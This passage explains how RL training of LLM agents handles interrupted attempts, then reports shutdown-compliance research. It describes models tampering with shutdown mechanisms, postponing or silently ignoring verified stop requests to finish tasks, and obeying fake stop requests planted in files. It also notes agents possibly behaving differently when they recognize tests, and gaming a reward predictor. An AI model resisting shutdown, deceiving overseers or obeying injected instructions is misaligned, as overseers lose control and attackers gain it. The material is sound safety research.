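*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which the agent gets a single reward when the interaction ends. For a software task, the reward might be 1 if the submitted code passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise.

Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods for this training. In a common one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times and the training program compares the attempts. The version in *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes the training of a software agent, gives each attempt this credit:

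Aᵢ = Rᵢ − average reward of the other attempts

If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, each success gets 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and each failure gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. The program then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

GRPO has no equivalent of the term that lets Q-learning ignore a forced stop. If somebody stops an attempt just before it would have succeeded and the program records a reward of 0, training makes every action in the attempt less likely, including the good ones.

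### Attempts that hit a limit

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. Sixty finish, and 30 of those succeed. The other 40 hit a limit, although five of them had already solved the task without submitting the solution and five more would have solved it with extra time. The average score depends on what the program does with the 40:

| Treatment of the cut-off attempts | Calculation | Average score |
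|---|---|---|
| Score them as failures | 30 / 100 | 0.30 |
| Drop them | 30 / 60 | 0.50 |
| Submit the unfinished work for half credit | (30 + 0.5 × 5) / 100 | 0.325 |
| Resume them later | (30 + 10) / 100 | 0.40 |

Only resuming them gives the score for attempts without a limit.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for reasoning models, at first penalized every answer that exceeded the length limit. This can penalize sound reasoning just for being long, and tight limits make the problem worse. In one experiment in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of answers initially exceeded a limit of roughly 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and all of those answers scored 0.

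*SWE-Master* reports the same problem with agents. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of time, tokens or turns, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting its code. These attempts scored 0, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. But 24.3% of the interrupted attempts had already fixed the bug, so about 5% of all attempts had succeeded but scored 0.

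Dropping attempts cut off by the length limit made training more stable in *DAPO*, although the paper also proposed a gradual penalty for length. In the later *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), dropping them helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens but hurt with a limit of 32,000. Perhaps an answer still unfinished after 32,000 tokens is more likely to be going badly, which would make a low score informative.

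In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a model to write code, with an actor and a critic like those of Conrad and colleagues' drone. When they dropped cut-off attempts from the training of both, the average reward of finished attempts rose, but the share of unfinished attempts approached 100%. They show that, with an accurate critic, this method maximizes the expected reward given that the attempt finishes. The model is therefore not penalized for failing to finish.

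For example, suppose a model can work quickly, finishing 90% of its attempts and getting half of those right, or slowly, finishing 20% and getting 80% of those right. If unfinished attempts are deleted, the average scores are 0.5 for the quick approach and 0.8 for the slow one. Training therefore favours the slow approach, although it solves only 16% of all tasks and the quick one solves 45%. Deleting interrupted trips from the warehouse log caused a similar bias, but here the model can increase the number of deleted attempts by working more slowly.

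Zhou and colleagues got better results by dropping cut-off attempts from the actor's training but keeping them in the critic's. Suppose half the attempts finish, with an average reward of 0.5, and the rest earn 0. The critic learns to predict 0.25, so the average finished attempt scores above the prediction and the actor learns to finish. Training was more stable, but around step 160 the share of unfinished attempts still jumped and the reward fell.

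When an agent reaches a limit, *SWE-Master* instead submits the agent's code as it stands and gives half the usual reward if the code works. It also tells the agent how many turns it has left. Both changes treat the limit as part of the task, as Pardo and colleagues did when they gave their hopper the remaining time. *SWE-Master* drops an attempt only if the computing infrastructure fails, for instance because a software container doesn't start. Such failures are unrelated to the agent's behaviour, so dropping those attempts should cause little bias.

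### Pausing and resuming

Many recent systems save unfinished attempts and resume them later. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) describes an early example, Kimi k1.5, which stored unfinished answers and continued them in a later training step. This saves computing time because the other attempts don't have to wait for the slowest one.

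*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes in detail how its training program interrupts agents. When a new version of the model is ready, a controller interrupts the old version, installs the new one, and lets the unfinished attempts continue. The interruption brings no reward or penalty, and the program trains only on completed attempts. *Iris* (2026) trains its search agent similarly. Its training program starts about twice as many sessions as it needs, stops the unfinished ones once enough have finished, and resumes them in the next step.

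Of the methods in use, this one comes closest to an idealized episode because the missing part does take place, though a slightly different model may complete it. *Iris* corrects for the difference between models with importance sampling, and limits the weights so that a few attempts can't dominate. *TeleChat to Xing4* records the probability the earlier model gave each token it chose, so that the program can make a similar correction.

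*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) points out that restarting interrupted attempts from scratch would create a bias toward short answers, because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption. Suppose half of a model's answers take one minute and half take ten, with a 5% chance of an interruption every minute. About 95% of the short answers and 60% of the long ones will finish without interruption. If the program restarts the others until they finish, 61% of the answers the model learns from will be short. DeepSeek's system avoids this by saving every token as the model writes it.

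The interruptions in these training reports come from limits, schedulers and faulty hardware. An operator who stops an agent in real use usually doesn't want it to resume. Still, developers could use the same technique to train agents to accept being stopped. They could interrupt some attempts on request, complete them in an isolated copy of the environment, and score the agent on the completed attempts.

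### Training on a predicted outcome

A program can also predict how an attempt would have ended. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B this way on simulated retail customer service. Their predictor compares an attempt in progress with earlier successes and failures at the same task. When its confidence is high enough, it stops the attempt and gives the agent the predicted outcome as its reward.

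The untrained model solved 20.8% of the test tasks, and ordinary GRPO raised this to 35.0%. With a confidence threshold of 80% and a quarter of the attempts always running to the end, the model solved 35.6% and training took 10.1% less computation. A version that let the predictor stop any attempt, and gave it examples from the start, saved 47.3% of the computation, but the model solved only 31.9% of the tasks. When this version's threshold was lowered to 70%, the saving rose to 63.0% and the share of tasks solved fell to 28.3%.

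These rewards are only as accurate as the predictor. In a separate test on similar tasks, it was correct for 74% of the attempts it stopped at the 80% threshold. Because it also stops attempts that seem certain to succeed, an agent could earn a reward by making its early steps look like those of a successful attempt. Gill and colleagues found no sign that the predicted rewards biased training, but they didn't test for deliberate deception.

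Other early-stopping methods don't predict both outcomes. Gholipour et al. describe ESPO, which stops attempts that seem to be going wrong and scores them as failures. It stopped 2.7% of attempts that would have succeeded, but it still scored 46.28% on a mathematics test, compared with 42.4% for a version that stopped the same share of attempts at random.

Gill and colleagues' experiment is the nearest published case to training a large language model on the score it would have received without interruption. The experiment was meant to save computation, and nobody asked the agent to shut down. No published study seems to have trained a large language model on such a score to remove its incentive to resist shutdown, though the idea is simple enough that a developer may have tried it privately. Hudson only described the transformed goal in a prompt, and MONA replaced later outcomes with an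 overseer's forecast to prevent reward hacking.

### Asking an agent to stop

Researchers have begun to test how trained models respond to shutdown. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models tools and a task to complete, but a shutdown mechanism would stop them before they finished. Some models interfered with the mechanism so that they could complete the task.

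In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test whether models obey a request to stop. They take a record of an agent at work, cut it off, add a shutdown request, and ask a model to continue from there. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its operator. Carrying on with the task also counts as non-compliance.

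The records come from SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). The six scenarios are a plain request to stop, an emergency halt ordered by an overseer, a production failure that needs the computers, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a nearly exhausted token budget. With seven models, six scenarios, 50 tasks or sessions from each source, and ten points of interruption, there are 63,000 trials.

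The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table gives percentages for Terminal-Bench, with and without the signature check. The last column covers trials in which the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. The agent should have ignored this request.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Obeyed a fake request |
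|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

A high rate of compliance is therefore not always a good sign. Without a signature check, Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine request but also most of the fake ones, so an attacker could easily stop it. Fable ignored almost all the fake requests and about a quarter of the genuine ones, but it obeyed every genuine request on these tasks when it could check the signature.

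Agents often resisted without saying so. In 77% of non-compliant responses in the tests without a signature check, the agent neither stopped nor registered a refusal or a delay. Usually it continued with its task, so monitors that detect only explicit refusals would miss most non-compliant responses.

### Why agents keep working

Biyani and colleagues had another model classify the reasons agents gave for not complying when a signature check was available. The table gives the percentage of non-compliant responses in each category except the one for other reasons.

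| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop but chooses "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

One explanation is that the agent has conflicting instructions and gives the task more weight than the request to stop. After the token-budget warning, for instance, Kimi decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In another trial, it confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't submitted its finished work.

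Doubt about who sent the request explains other cases, particularly for Qwen on Terminal-Bench, although Qwen seldom used the signature check that could have resolved this doubt. It does not explain the 60.8% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat that came after the agent had confirmed the signature. Some of the remaining cases look like mistakes, such as when an agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

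Resistance could also be a habit from training. An agent that earns a reward only for submitted work may learn to keep working until it finishes, even if nobody trained it to avoid shutdown. Many theorists also expect a capable agent to avoid shutdown because continuing to run helps with almost any goal. A model's stated reasons can't show which explanation is right, because they may not be what caused its behaviour.

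Cancelling the task produced the least non-compliance in all three sets of trials with a signature check, which is some evidence that agents were protecting the task and not themselves. But the cancellation message was also the only one that didn't tell the agent to stop or terminate, so an agent that wanted to keep running had less reason to object. A cleaner test would be to ask agents to shut down just after they had submitted their work, when an agent that cared only about the task would have no reason to resist.

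### What compliance tests leave out

ShutdownMod measures what an agent does after it receives a shutdown request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the test covers obedience but not vigilance or caution. It omits caution because it doesn't check whether stopping at that moment would leave something dangerous half done. The experiment by Schlatter and colleagues covers more than ShutdownMod does, because the agent could reach the shutdown mechanism.

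The trials also cover only goals given in the agent's instructions. A model might have acquired another goal in training, and it might resist more strongly when a shutdown threatens that goal. Biyani and colleagues suggest testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals. In the benchmark trials, the agent's commands had no effect, so nobody saw how far an agent would go to finish its work.

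### When a model recognizes the test

A shutdown test is a kind of idealized episode, since researchers score the agent in a constructed situation and hope that it will behave the same way in real use. The agent may behave differently if it can tell the two apart, as the gridworld agents did when they took the forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. Suppose an agent resists 5% of shutdown requests in real use and in tests it doesn't recognize, but none in tests it recognizes. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, researchers will measure a resistance rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in real use.

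Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each record came from a test. The table gives the average estimates.

| Source | Before the shutdown request | With the request and the response |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |

The benchmark tasks looked like tests even before a shutdown request was added. The real conversations didn't, but adding the request made them look much more like tests. Even so, their score of 0.788 is close to the average of 0.807 that the judges gave a separate collection of records from real use. The judges clearly tend to overestimate how likely a record is to be a test, so these figures are more useful for comparing sources than as actual probabilities. Requests that came late in a conversation looked more natural, averaging 0.74 compared with 0.85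 for early ones.

These estimates come from outside judges, and the models under test may have noticed more or less than the judges did. The rates of non-compliance don't establish whether recognizing a test affected the models' behavior. SWE-chat looked least like a test, but its rate of 1.4% lies between those of the two benchmarks. The sources also differ in their tasks and scoring rules, so the effect of recognition would be hard to isolate even if it were large.

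### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

In ShutdownMod, a stop depends on the agent choosing to comply. The 2026 Singapore Consensus instead recommends stopping mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning. The controller in *TeleChat to Xing4* already does something similar during training, interrupting the model without needing its agreement. The Consensus also recommends milder measures, such as slowing, pausing or isolating an agent, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary.

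With such a mechanism, an agent that refuses one in ten requests to stop would still stop every time, provided it can't reach the mechanism or act through a copy of itself elsewhere. But an agent that hides a mistake or reassures its operator can keep running without tampering with the mechanism.
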